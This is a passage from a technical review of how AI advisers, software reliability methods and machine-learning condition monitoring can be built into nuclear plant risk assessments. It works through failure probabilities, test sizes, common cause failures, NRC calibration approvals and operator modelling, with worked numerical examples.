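The alarm filter is the hardest tool to assign to a level. Bye describes it as a possible addition to the operators' analysis of the alarms, which fits Level 2. But if the filter removes alarms from the screen, the crew can't vet its decisions because they never see them, and the tool effectively operates at Level 3.

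For the level controller, the analyst should list the controller's error separately from the crew's chance to correct it. Bye worries that analysts will define an automation failure as the human's failure to detect it, which blames the operator. That definition would also hide how often the controller goes wrong.

### Whether AI adds new ways to fail

Screening assumes that the analyst knows roughly what kinds of failure to look for. Researchers disagree about whether the existing lists of failure types are good enough for AI.

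Bye accepts that digital controls and automation can create failure modes that HRA has to consider. He answers "Maybe not" when he asks whether AI will add more than ordinary automation does. He focuses on the person's role, and a person who supervises a machine has much the same job whether the machine runs on written rules or a neural network. He therefore expects HRA methods that start from the human to remain usable.

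Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, are less confident. A deep-learning system may have billions of parameters, so nobody can reliably predict what it will do, and they think this could produce "unexpected new error types". They also expect any analysis of a system that keeps learning to go out of date quickly. These problems make HEPs harder to calculate. The authors also describe operators gradually checking and understanding the AI less as it improves, until they are only nominally in charge.

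Experience from the 1980s gives Bye some support. At Kuosheng, supervisors neglected their other displays in favour of a tracker built from written rules, so overreliance doesn't require machine learning. A plant can remove one of Skogstad and colleagues' concerns by stopping a model from learning after installation. It is harder to stop the crew's habits from changing, and an HEP measured in the first month may be too low after the tool has given good advice for five years.

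The case for new failure modes is stronger for the machine itself. Adelard says AI components can fail differently from conventional ones, and that some of their errors show no symptoms because the wrong answer looks plausible. Bye himself says language models have a "completely different potential for hallucinating", and he asks whether AI will bring common cause failures that analysts haven't thought of. None of these authors gives failure counts from operating plants, so their disagreement rests on reasoning about how the systems work.

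An analyst may only need to ask whether the PRA already has an event that covers the consequence. If an adviser's invented sensor reading delays feed and bleed, the existing event "crew fails to start feed and bleed" can cover it with a different probability. Most human errors in a PRA are steps the crew fails to take, but bad advice can also persuade a crew to do something harmful. Suppose an adviser wrongly reports that a healthy auxiliary feedwater pump is about to destroy itself, and the crew switches it off. The fault tree in the feedwater example has no event for that, so the analyst would have to add one. The analyst would also need to reconsider the HEP for feed and bleed, because a crew that trusts the adviser about the pump may also trust it about what to do next.

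## Giving the tool itself a failure probability

An AI tool included in the risk model needs its own basic events, just as a pump has events for failing to start and failing to keep running. A diagnosis adviser can fail in at least four ways, shown here with examples from a loss of feedwater.

| Failure mode | Example | What the crew has |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The program crashes or freezes | No advice |
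| Late output | It recommends feed and bleed after the core has begun to overheat | Advice they can no longer use |
| Wrong output | It reports a negative water level | Advice they can see is wrong |
| Plausible but misleading output | It blames a faulty level sensor and recommends waiting | A reason to do the wrong thing |

Engineers already sort digital failures in similar ways. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), which INL researchers wrote, collects several lists of failure types. One covers programs that crash, hang or respond late. Another, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, separates obviously wrong results from wrong results that look normal. None of these lists is internationally agreed, so analysts have to define the failure events for each tool.

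The four events go under an OR gate in a fault tree, because any of them leaves the crew without good advice. If their probabilities are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 (all invented), the adviser fails in about 1% of accidents. But the analyst shouldn't merge them into one event, because misleading advice does more damage than a blank screen.

In the feedwater example, feed and bleed failed with probability 0.05 without an adviser and 0.03 with a good one. Suppose misleading advice raises that to 0.5, a figure that would really have to come from an analysis of the crew:

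- Good advice: 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297
- No advice, late advice or obviously wrong advice: 0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0003
- Misleading advice: 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002

The total is 0.032, so this adviser still helps. If it misled the crew in more than about 4 percent of these accidents, the plant would be better off without it.

### Idaho's framework for digital controls

INL has been developing ways to put software failures into PRAs since 2019. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes three relevant tools. RESHA finds the possible failures, and BAHAMAS and ORCAS estimate their probabilities.

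The framework is meant to replace the common rule of thumb that a software failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, the limit for the strictest safety level in the international standard IEC 61508. Chen, Bao and Shorthill (2024) call this figure "overly conservative" in *LWRS Efforts on Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital Software Systems*.

**RESHA** stands for Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis. The analyst breaks the control system into its physical components, marks which ones back each other up, and builds a fault tree that includes both hardware and software failures. Each piece of software can go wrong in four ways. For an automatic emergency brake in a car, they are:

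- It does not act when it should, and the car hits the one in front.
- It acts when it shouldn't, and the car brakes for a squirrel.
- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

For software that supplies information instead of commands, the last type becomes a value that is too high, too low or not a number. The analyst then checks whether several redundant branches use the same software, because one defect could make them all fail.

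RESHA also helps analysts assign a failure to the right component. Suppose rain makes the car's range sensor report an obstacle that isn't there. The brake software then does what its programmers intended, and rewriting it would not fix the sensor. The same applies to a plant adviser that reads a faulty level indicator. An analyst using RESHA for an adviser would still need to divide "wrong value" into obvious and plausible errors, because they affect the crew so differently.

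**BAHAMAS** is the Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Reliability Analysis of Software. It is for software with little or no test data, such as a design at an early stage. It treats programmers much as HRA treats operators:

1. Choose the software failure to estimate.
2. List the development tasks in which someone could introduce a defect.
3. Assign an HEP to each task.
4. Judge how well the reviews would catch the errors.
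5. Combine these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to get the probability of the failure.

This much simplified example uses invented numbers. A programmer forgets a necessary check with probability 0.01, and reviewers miss one such mistake in ten, so the defect survives with probability 0.001. If one demand in five would trigger it, the software fails with probability 0.0002 per demand. That figure is an average over all the programs the team might have written. The program they wrote either has no such defect or fails on a fifth of its demands.

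In an INL case study of a reactor trip system, BAHAMAS gave a total software failure probability of 0.000187, nearly twice the 0.0001 that INL's researchers consider too conservative. The comparison is rough because the total may cover more than one basic event. The NRC study also criticises the case study's reliance on assumed data, which limits its use in licensing.

**ORCAS**, or Orthogonal Defect Classification for Assessing Software Reliability, is for software that has been through testing. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Orthogonal Defect Classification for Software Reliability Analysis*, describe how it works. Testers sort each defect into a class according to how they fixed it. A missing test for division by zero, for instance, is a "checking" defect. The analyst estimates the probability of each class and uses past bug reports to estimate how often that class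 causes each type of failure:

P(failure type) = sum over classes of P(failure type | defect class) × P(defect class)

Chen and colleagues tried this on the software of a pressure and temperature sensor from a university drone laboratory. In 10,687 tests it had two algorithm defects and six checking defects. They assumed that each test represented an hour of use and left out one failure type that did not apply to a sensor that reports continuously. The remaining types accounted for about 86 percent of algorithm defects and 76 percent of checking defects:

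- Algorithm: 2 / 10,687 × 0.86 = 0.00016 per hour
- Checking: 6 / 10,687 × 0.76 = 0.00042 per hour

Chen and colleagues present the total, about 0.00059 failures per hour, as a maximum because the developers repair the defects they find. The rate depends heavily on how much time each test is assumed to represent. If each test represented one minute, the same results would give a rate 60 times higher. Chen and colleagues also warn that more defects might appear under heavy workloads or configuration changes, which the testers had not tried.

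The table that links defects to failures is another weak point. Its bug reports come from open-source databases, a driving program and an operating system for small devices. An algorithm defect had a 14 percent chance of causing an unneeded action in the February 2024 version of the table, and a 53 percent chance in the version that Shorthill and colleagues published that September. Some of the rarer combinations of defect and failure had uncertainties of more than 100 percent.

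If thorough testing finds no defects in the software, ORCAS has nothing to classify and the analyst goes back to BAHAMAS. The failure probability of such software therefore comes from estimates of how often programmers and reviewers make mistakes.

### What a trained network lacks

Much of the information these methods need does not exist for a trained network. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned from examples.

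| Input | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written requirements for each function | Examples and a target error rate, with no rule for each input |
| Development errors | HEPs for writing and reviewing code | No established HEPs for choosing or labelling training data |
| Defect classes | Algorithm, checking, timing and others | Usable for the surrounding code, but not for the weights |
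| Test coverage | Share of the program's branches that tests have exercised | Little meaning, because many networks run the same arithmetic for every input |
| Test results | Number of tests and failures | The same |

When a neural network misreads a rare transient, its developers also have no faulty line of code to fix. They can retrain it, but retraining can introduce new errors, so they can't assume it has one fewer defect.

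RESHA is still useful because an analyst can list a network's harmful outputs without knowing how it produces them. BAHAMAS and ORCAS can cover the ordinary code that collects the sensor readings and displays the answer. Shorthill and colleagues add a separate method for judging individual predictions in learned control systems. The analyst mostly has to rely on test results to estimate the network's overall failure probability.

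### How many tests are enough

If a tool's true failure probability is *p*, it passes *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5 percent, because any worse tool would have an even smaller chance of a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Showing that a tool fails less than once in 10,000 demands therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. If there is one failure, the number rises to about 47,000.

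An adviser may not need such a low failure probability. The adviser in the invented example was worth having as long as it misled the crew in fewer than 4 percent of accidents, and about 75 feedwater accidents without misleading advice would be enough to show that. A learned shutdown system would need the much longer test because it has to work almost every time.

The calculation works only if the tests are representative, which requires several things:

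- **The mix of conditions matches the accident in the PRA.** If only 1 percent of 30,000 tests involve a loss of feedwater, the analyst has 300 relevant tests, and the upper bound for that accident is 1 percent.
- **The tests are independent.** Developers could simulate 60 accidents and run each 500 times with slightly different sensor noise. If the tool gets all 500 versions of an accident right or wrong together, the sample is closer to 60 than to 30,000, and the bound is about 5 percent.
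- **The simulated plant behaves like the real one**, including its slow, noisy and broken sensors.
- **The testers can recognise a wrong answer.** They know the cause of an accident they simulated, but the best response to it may be open to argument.
- **The tool does not change.** If developers retrain it on the tests it failed, they need new tests to measure the result.

Thirty thousand simulator runs may be affordable. Making them representative of an accident that no plant has experienced is much harder.

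### Testing rare conditions more heavily

Testers can avoid spending most of their effort on common conditions by using an operational profile, an estimate of how often the tool will receive each kind of input. Dong and colleagues (2022) developed this approach for trained classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divided the inputs into small cells, estimated how often real inputs would fall into each cell, and measured how often the classifier was wrong there. They then multiplied each cell's frequency by its error rate and added the results to get the overall failure probability.

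Here is an invented example with only three cells:

| Condition | Share of demands | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 90% | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| One sensor drifting | 9% | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Two sensors failed | 1% | 0.2 | 0.002 |

The total is 0.0038, and more than half of it comes from the rarest condition, two failed sensors. Under the 3/*n* method, testers who follow the real mix would run only one test in a hundred in that condition. An operational profile lets them run thousands of such tests and then give the result its proper weight of 1 percent.

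A PRA already has some of these weights because it estimates how often each accident and equipment failure occurs, but it doesn't estimate how likely each exact pattern of sensor readings is. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of sensors. Twenty sensors with ten possible ranges each would give 10^20 cells, so testers would have to group them and hope that the tool behaves similarly within each group.

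The case studies by Dong and colleagues involved autonomous vehicles underwater and on land, where developers can at least record ordinary trips. Plant developers have few real accidents to build a profile from, and any error in the profile directly changes the tool's estimated failure probability. If two sensors fail in 5 percent of accidents instead of 1 percent, that condition alone contributes 0.01.

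### When several tools fail together

A plant might install two diagnosis tools so that one can catch the other's mistakes. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistake. PRAs often describe this with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that affect all the redundant components at once. With two tools that each give misleading advice in 0.004 of accidents, again an invented figure, the results are:

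| Beta factor | Probability that both mislead the crew |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.000016 |
| 0.05 | About 0.0002 |
| 1 (always together) | 0.004 |

The range spans a factor of 250, and analysts have proposed beta factors near both ends. According to the NRC study, EPRI has suggested 0.05 for digital components whose designers followed its engineering process. Nordic analysts often use 1 for identical software, because two copies contain the same bug and will usually fail together when given the same inputs.

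Experience with conventional software suggests that a shared defect doesn't always cause a shared failure. EPRI reviewed 49 events in US digital safety systems from 1987 to 2006. In 27 of them, the same defect existed in several redundant channels, but none led to a common cause failure of the whole system. The sample is small, and because safety systems rarely have to act, the conditions that would trigger a shared defect may never have occurred.

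Two AI tools can share a cause of failure in several ways, and a shared sensor is the easiest to model. The analyst adds the faulty sensor to the fault tree as one event that affects both tools, and the crew too if they rely on the same reading. The NRC study recommends explicit modelling like this when a single digital failure affects several plant systems. A beta factor is more suitable for redundant copies that fail for the same reason.

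**Shared training data** are harder to deal with. Two networks with different designs may learn the same error from the same simulator. Testers can look for shared errors by giving both networks the same cases. Suppose each network is wrong in 40 of 10,000 representative cases, and both are wrong in 10 of the 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong in less than one case, so the result suggests a beta factor of about 0.25 (10/40). But if the simulator misrepresents an accident, both networks can give the wrong answer for the real plant and still pass the test.

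Tools that look unrelated can fail together if they share a vendor. A pump monitor and a diagnosis adviser might use the same underlying model or receive the same faulty update on the same day. Plants may not know what their tools share. In one case in the NRC study, years after installation, the relays that controlled emergency diesel generators turned out to contain software that could have made them fail together. A plant buying AI tools would need to ask each vendor which model, training data and update system it uses.

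### What operating records can show

Records from real plants would avoid the problem of an unrealistic simulator. For the NRC study, INL researchers examined whether existing records could support failure probabilities for digital systems in general. They searched two databases:

| | Reports to the NRC, 2016–2023 | Industry database, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital events | 43 of 1,580 reports | 636 possible events |
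| Involving hardware | 23 | 489 |
| Involving software | 20 | 178 |

In the industry database, 31 events involved both hardware and software. The digital failures reported to the NRC caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, or 5.6 percent of all such shutdowns in the period. These failures included turbine and feedwater control failures, which can start an accident sequence in a PRA.

The records are much less useful for calculating a probability, because the industry database has the number of demands and hours of operation for pumps and valves but not for software. The NRC study contrasts this with an estimate for commercial aviation, where researchers had 67 computer-related incidents over about 336 million hours in service. That gives about two failures per 10 million hours, which is probably too low because reporting was voluntary.

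Analysts could substitute the operating hours of the hardware that the software controls, but the count would include only hardware with a recorded digital failure. If 2 of 100 identical controllers fail in a year and the analyst counts only those two controllers' hours, the estimated failure rate will be 50 times too high. The industry database also gives no known cause for 61 percent of the software-related events.

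Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) concluded in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the data are "not yet sufficient" for routine estimates of digital component reliability. They think the records can already help analysts choose which failures to include in a fault tree. They want plants to record the type of device, how many are installed, how often they operate and why they fail.

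An AI adviser's software can log every question and answer along with its version number, so counting demands could be easier than for a pump. Failures would be harder to count, because a plausible wrong answer looks like a success in the log unless someone discovers the mistake.

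## Using machine-learning condition monitoring to set equipment failure rates

A condition monitor tracks signs of wear in a machine, such as vibration, temperature or motor current, and warns staff before the machine fails. It is easier to model in a PRA than an AI adviser is, because pumps and valves already have failure rates based on decades of records. The analyst still has to estimate how much the monitor changes those rates and check whether the records already include its effect.

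### Where a failure rate comes from

Most plants have too few pump failures to estimate a failure rate from their own records. A pump that has never failed would get a rate of zero, which is unrealistic. Analysts therefore start from a generic rate for similar pumps across the industry and use Bayes' rule to adjust it with the plant's own experience.

In the usual version, the analyst describes the generic rate with a gamma distribution. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, work like earlier experience of *α* failures in *β* hours. If the plant then records *n* failures in *t* hours, the updated average rate is:

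(*α* + *n*) / (*β* + *t*)

Suppose the generic data are equivalent to 2 failures in 200,000 hours, or 10 per million hours, and the plant's own pump has failed once in 50,000 hours. (Numbers here and in later examples are invented unless a source is named.) The plant's record alone gives 20 failures per million hours. Combining the two gives 3 / 250,000, or 12 per million. If the pump had not failed in those 50,000 hours, the updated rate would be 8 per million.

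Mandelli, Wang and colleagues at INL note in *Integration of Data Analytics with Plant System Health Program* (2020) that plants typically update their PRAs every two years. They object that the resulting failure rates summarise past experience and ignore the equipment's current condition. A pump with a grinding bearing gets the same failure rate as one serviced yesterday.

Analysts can use a monitor to lower the long-run failure rate, to adjust the failure probability as symptoms appear, or to replace that probability with a measure of how close the machine is to failing.

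### Lowering the long-run rate

Take a standby pump, which sits idle until the plant needs it. It fails 10 times per million hours, and staff test it every 720 hours, about once a month. If it breaks between tests, it stays broken until the next one, so each failure lasts half the interval on average:

0.00001 × 720 / 2 = 0.0036

This is the pump's average unavailability, the chance that it is out of action when an accident starts.

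In this example, the pump now has a monitor that catches 60 percent of failures early enough for staff to prevent them. The monitor also raises two false alarms a year, and each takes the pump out of service for eight hours of maintenance.

| Source of unavailability | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures | 0.0036 | 0.4 × 0.0036 = 0.00144 |
| False alarms | 0 | 2 × 8 / 8,760 = 0.00183 |
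| Total | 0.0036 | 0.00327 |

The monitor prevents 60 percent of the failures but reduces unavailability by only 9 percent. A pump like this fails about once in 11 years, so staff would deal with roughly 38 false alarms for every failure the monitor detected. If unnecessary maintenance reaches about 19 hours a year, the monitor no longer reduces unavailability.

Intrusive maintenance can also leave equipment in worse condition, through human error or a defective replacement part, as Mandelli and colleagues point out. If each false alarm had a 1 percent chance of leaving the pump unable to start, and nobody noticed until the next monthly test, that would add another 0.0008 to the pump's unavailability. The monitored pump would then be out of action more often than the unmonitored one.

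The monitor looks better when the plant has two pumps, because staff can avoid servicing both at once but can't prevent undetected failures from overlapping. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 0.000013 for the chance that two unmonitored pumps are both unavailable. With monitors, the chance that both are broken is 0.000002, and the chance that one is in maintenance while the other is broken is 0.000005. The total is 43 percent lower than without monitors. These estimates leave out common cause failures, which a shared monitor might miss in both pumps.

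The 60 percent figure needs the most evidence. A bearing may be noisy for weeks before it fails, while an electrical fault may give no warning, so the analyst needs a detection rate for each type of failure. A standby pump is especially hard to monitor because its bearings don't vibrate while it is idle. Mandelli and colleagues note that much of the equipment a plant relies on in an accident produces data only during periodic tests. A detection rate measured on pumps that run all day may therefore be too high for a pump that runs for an hour a month.

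### Making the probability depend on symptoms

Researchers at MIT used a machine's current symptoms to estimate its probability of failure. Their Bayesian network links faults to symptoms, so an engineer can use it to predict the vibration from a worn bearing or to estimate from the vibration how likely the bearing is to be worn.

Suppose 20 pumps in every 1,000 have a worn bearing. High vibration shows up in 90 percent of the worn pumps and 5 percent of the healthy ones, which makes 18 worn pumps and 49 healthy ones. Only 27 percent of the vibrating pumps are therefore worn. If a worn pump has a 10 percent chance of failing in the next month and a healthy one has a 0.3 percent chance, the results are:

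| Vibration | Share of pumps | Chance of a worn bearing | Chance of failure within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.7% | 27% | 2.9% |
| Normal | 93.3% | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Not measured | 100% | 2% | 0.49% |

The average failure probability over the high and normal readings is still 0.49 percent. Measuring vibration makes the pumps more reliable only once somebody repairs the worn ones. An analyst who uses the lower probability when a pump's reading is normal also has to use the higher one when the reading is high.

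More symptoms can sharpen the estimate. If 70 percent of worn bearings and 10 percent of healthy ones run hot, a pump that is both hot and vibrating has a 72 percent chance of being worn. This calculation assumes that heat and vibration are independent given the bearing's condition. If a heavy load can cause both, the network has to include the load, or the calculation will count its effects twice as evidence of wear.

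MIT CANES's *Symptom-Based Conditional Failure Probability Estimation for Selected Structures, Systems, and Components* (2020) describes the method and a case study of a motor-driven centrifugal pump. The work was part of a project on operator support and autonomous control for advanced reactors. Zhao, Wang and Golay's *Bayesian Network–Based Fault Diagnostic System for Nuclear Power Plant Assets* (2023) presents case studies of a pump and an electric motor. It focuses on equipment that fails fairly often and matters to risk, mostly in the part of the plant that turns steam into electricity.

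These case studies were meant to show that the method is feasible. Zhao and colleagues identify data availability as a challenge, and their networks can combine operating records with expert judgement where records are scarce. These judgements can greatly affect the results. If high vibration occurs in 1 percent of healthy pumps instead of 5 percent, the chance that a pump with high vibration is worn rises from 27 to 65 percent.

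Other groups have tried similar approaches. A University of Pittsburgh team that included Cole used a Bayesian network to forecast a centrifugal pump's remaining life from its current state. *Fault Diagnosis for Key Nuclear Power Plant Systems and Equipment* (2026), co-written by staff of the Chinese operator China General Nuclear, combines Bayesian networks with knowledge graphs, which store the relationships between components and faults.

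Calculating an annual core damage frequency requires long-run average failure probabilities, so probabilities that change from week to week are more useful for short-term decisions, such as delaying the disassembly of one auxiliary feedwater pump because the other has started to vibrate.

### Measuring the margin to failure

Mandelli and colleagues would go further and drop probability for this purpose. They argue that it rarely helps the engineers who decide what to repair, who already think in terms of safety margins. In their proposal, the margin runs from 1 for a healthy component to 0 for a failed one.

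Their 2020 example has two pumps, either of which can do the job, and one control valve that the system can't do without.

| Fault | How they measure the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Valve cracking | Time the valve takes to open and close, with a limit of 4 seconds | 0.8 |
| Pump 1 bearings | Remaining life predicted from vibration | 0.5 |
| Pump 1 motor winding | Time until the next five-yearly rewinding | 0.6 |
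| Pump 2 bearings | Remaining life predicted from vibration | 0.2 |
| Pump 2 motor winding | Time until the next five-yearly rewinding | 0.4 |

They keep the fault tree but change the arithmetic. Either fault can disable a pump, so each pump takes its lower margin, 0.5 for pump 1 and 0.2 for pump 2. The system loses both pumps only when both margins reach zero, so the pair's margin is the distance from that point:

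√(0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.54

The valve alone can also disable the system, so the system's margin is the lower of 0.8 and 0.54, which is 0.54. The calculation also shows where maintenance would help. A small improvement to pump 1's bearings raises the system's margin more than twice as much as the same improvement to pump 2's.

These numbers depend partly on modelling choices. Mandelli and colleagues list three ways to measure distance, and the other two would give the system a margin of 0.5 or 0.7. The windings' margins also depend only on the calendar. A margin of 0.4 means that two of the five years remain before the next rewinding, whatever the winding's condition.

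A margin can't go into an event tree either, because it isn't a probability. Mandelli and colleagues warn against adding or multiplying margins as if they were probabilities. An analyst could convert a margin to a probability using the records of similar machines. If 200 monthly readings from similar pumps were close to 0.2, and four of them were followed by a failure within a month, the probability of failure within a month at that margin would be about 2 percent. But this needs a record of failures, which a good maintenance programme tries to prevent.

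INL later tried the method on real data from a pressurized-water reactor. In *Application of Margin-Based Methods to Assess System Health*, Mandelli, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied the circulating water system, which cools the steam after it leaves the turbine and isn't classed as safety equipment. They used maintenance logs to label past faults, then combined 18 kinds of data, such as temperature and vibration, into a margin, partly with statistical methods and partly with machine-learning classifiers. Sensor failures had left gaps in the data.

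The system's margin fell to zero when the recorded failures occurred. This is encouraging, but the method measures how close a machine is to the conditions seen in past failures, so a failure that helped to define zero will score close to zero. Failures that the developers had kept out of the data would be a better test. The margin also fluctuated considerably for two of the three faults shown, which Mandelli and colleagues say is common when healthy and faulty readings differ only slightly. These fluctuations could cause more of the false alarms that cancelled most of the benefit in the standby pump example.

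They consider ordinary failure probabilities suitable for fixed choices, such as how often to test a pump, and margins suitable for deciding whether a pump needs attention now. A plant could reasonably use the PRA to set the test interval and the margin to decide which pump the maintenance crew looks at first.

### When the records already include the monitor

When condition monitoring prevents a failure, that failure does not appear in the records analysts use to evaluate the monitor. Suppose a group of pumps would have failed 100 times in 10 million hours, but monitoring prevented 60 of those failures. The records would contain 40 failures, or 4 per million hours, which is the correct rate for a monitored pump. An analyst who multiplies this rate by 0.4 to credit the monitor counts its benefit twice and gets 1.6 per million hours, which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

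Industry data usually come from a mixture of plants. If monitored pumps supplied half the hours in this example, the combined rate would be 7 per million. Multiplying by 0.4 would give 2.8, still 30 percent too low. An analyst who knows the mixture can recover the rate without monitoring:

7 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 10 per million hours

The correct rate for a monitored pump is then 0.4 × 10, or 4 per million.

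The mixture may be hard to determine because plants checked their machines long before they bought machine-learning tools. Mandelli and colleagues list vibration analysis, oil analysis and infrared imaging as common checks on rotating equipment. If those checks already prevent 40 percent of failures and a new tool raises the total to 60 percent, then of every 100 failures that would occur without any checks, the number that still occur falls from 60 to 40. The new tool therefore reduces the current failure rate by a third, not by 60 percent.

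Counting early repairs as prevented failures creates the opposite problem, because nobody can be sure that a pump would have failed without the repair. Ten million hours is about 1,140 pump-years. At two false alarms per pump each year, staff would have visited healthy pumps nearly 2,300 times. If the plants recorded all of those visits as prevented failures, the monitor would seem to catch 98 percent of failures instead of 60 percent.

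To avoid both errors, plants would need to record what staff found when they opened the machine, which monitor was running and what prompted the repair. Older data may not provide this information reliably. Mandelli and colleagues describe maintenance information scattered across databases, paper and microfiche, with some records contradicting others. They also suggest that a random failure rate may not adequately model a fault that staff continually monitor and repair.

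### What the NRC accepted for sensor calibration

The NRC has already let plants use monitoring in place of one kind of routine check. Nuclear plants measure pressure, water level and flow with pressure transmitters, whose readings can slowly drift from the true value. Staff traditionally recalibrate the transmitters when the reactor shuts down for refuelling. In 2020 Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS) asked the NRC to accept a method for identifying which transmitters need recalibration, so that plants could skip recalibrating the others. An NRC acceptance form cites the staff's final safety evaluation of 11 August 2021.

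The software averages the readings from a group of sensors that measure the same thing and flags any sensor that strays too far from the average. This method isn't machine learning, but the NRC's questions would apply equally to a machine-learning monitor. *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes the evidence used to answer those questions.

The staff first wanted to know which faults the method could find. AMS cited studies that identified 35 ways the transmitters could fail, 31 of which drift monitoring could detect. The staff accepted that it would miss the other four partly because ordinary calibration doesn't find them either.

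They also looked at a direct comparison. The Sizewell B plant in England had run the monitoring alongside its manual calibrations, with these results:

| Result | Share of calibrations |
|---|---|
| Both methods agreed | 81.8% |
| Monitoring flagged a sensor that manual calibration found acceptable | 17.7% |
| Manual calibration found a bad sensor that monitoring had missed | 0.5% |

The 0.5 percent is a share of all calibrations, not of the bad sensors. According to AMS, about 10 percent of transmitters need adjusting after a typical fuel cycle. If that was also true at Sizewell, the monitoring missed about one bad sensor in 20, and roughly two-thirds of its warnings were unnecessary. False alarms are much less of a problem here than they were for the standby pump, because an unnecessary warning only leads to a calibration that the old schedule would have required anyway.

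The staff worried most about a whole group of sensors drifting together, because their average would drift too and the software would not detect the problem. AMS compared monitoring results with later calibrations for hundreds of transmitters and found no case of this. The draft still requires plants to explain how they will use a "backstop", a maximum interval within which they must calibrate at least one sensor in each group by hand.

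Good agreement during normal operation is also little evidence that a sensor will work in accident conditions, because its readings may never approach the level that would shut the reactor down. If a plant can't show that the sensor will work near that level, it has to keep calibrating it on the old schedule.

An earlier approval had little effect. Shumaker reports in *Resolving the Regulatory Issues with Implementation of Online Monitoring Technologies* that the NRC accepted the general approach in 2000 with 14 conditions, some of which the industry found too restrictive and expensive. Shumaker led the later work at AMS, and *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (Shumaker, 2023) reports that the US Department of Energy sponsored it. The 2021 draft has five action items for each plant. AMS says that six reactor units have received licence amendments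 to use the method.

The approval changes when plants calibrate their sensors, but it doesn't give the sensors a lower failure rate in the PRA, so an analyst would still have to work out the effect. Suppose a plant calibrates a quarter as often and the monitor misses one drifting sensor in 20. The missed sensors stay wrong for four times as long, so hidden drift causes 0.05 × 4, or one-fifth, of the unavailability it caused before. If the whole group drifts together, the monitor misses the drift, and unavailability from that cause could be four times higher unless the backstop calibrations come more often.

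## Modelling the operator who receives AI advice

Unlike a condition monitor, which changes how often equipment fails, an adviser changes what people do, so its value depends on how the crew responds to it. The feedwater example assumed that crews fail at feed and bleed half the time after misleading advice. An analyst would need to justify that figure, and the research is of little help. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), a paper on people and AI working together in process plants, puts the joint analysis of AI failure and human error first on its list of gaps.

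Analysts have two main options. They can treat the AI adviser as a feature of the control room and adjust a performance shaping factor (PSF), or they can add branches to the event tree for whether the advice is right and what the crew does with it. Adjusting a PSF is much quicker, but it hides the cases in which the adviser does harm.

### Adjusting the existing factors

Skogstad and colleagues suggest four PSFs that could include an AI tool:

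- **Ergonomics.** SPAR-H and Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, both count software here.
- **Complexity.** A tool that sorts out conflicting readings can simplify a diagnosis, but automation can also add work. The airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger has described how a late runway change now means resetting several systems, when a skilled pilot could work it out faster alone.
- **Training.** The crew may or may not know what the tool can do and when to doubt it.
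- **Teamwork.** Petro-HRA has a factor for this, which would suit an AI that works more like a colleague than a program. Skogstad and colleagues say that this still seems like science fiction.

Skogstad and colleagues consider this perhaps the easiest of the problems AI creates for HRA. Nobody chose the methods' numerical values with AI in mind, so they would rather have new task types and factors designed for AI if analysts keep using HRA methods of this kind.

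Having four possible places also makes it easy to count the same benefit more than once. If an analyst gives the adviser a multiplier of 0.5 each for ergonomics, complexity and training, the estimated probability of a diagnosis error falls to one-eighth of its original value, although the plant has added only one tool. (These multipliers and the other numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.)

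A more basic problem is that a performance shaping factor (PSF) describes a condition that lasts for the whole task, such as a clear display or a tired crew. An AI adviser can be right in one accident and wrong in the next, even with the same display and crew. A single multiplier has to average over both cases, and that average depends on the adviser's error rate.

Hildebrandt (2026) proposes two extra multipliers on the *SPAR-H* page of *Nuclear AI Wiki*, an online knowledge base that draws on six reports he wrote at the Institute for Energy Technology, where Bye also works. One multiplier is for the AI's reliability, and the other is for how well the operator's trust matches that reliability. But multiplying them misrepresents how they interact. Too much trust does no harm if the adviser is always right, but its multiplier would still raise the HEP. The wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors*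 page says that the values for such factors have no empirical basis.

### Lee, Kim and Seong's network

Researchers in South Korea tried branching well before language models. Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, modelled a ruptured steam generator tube in a pressurized-water reactor. In their scenario, the pressure sensors had all failed together, so the reactor did not shut down automatically, and the operator had to recognise the accident and shut the reactor down by hand.

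They divided the operator's job into reading the instruments, diagnosing the accident, choosing the response and carrying it out, and considered a computer aid for each step. For some of the aids, they could take human error probabilities from THERP, the 1983 handbook. For example, a skilled operator under a normal workload misreads an analogue indicator with probability 0.003 and a digital one with probability 0.001. They had no such numbers for a fault diagnosis system, so they assumed it was right 95, 99 or 99.9 percent of the time.

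Their model compares the operator's own diagnosis with the computer's. With different symbols, their formula is:

P(right diagnosis) = *d*(1 − *q*) + *d* *q* *k* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)*r*

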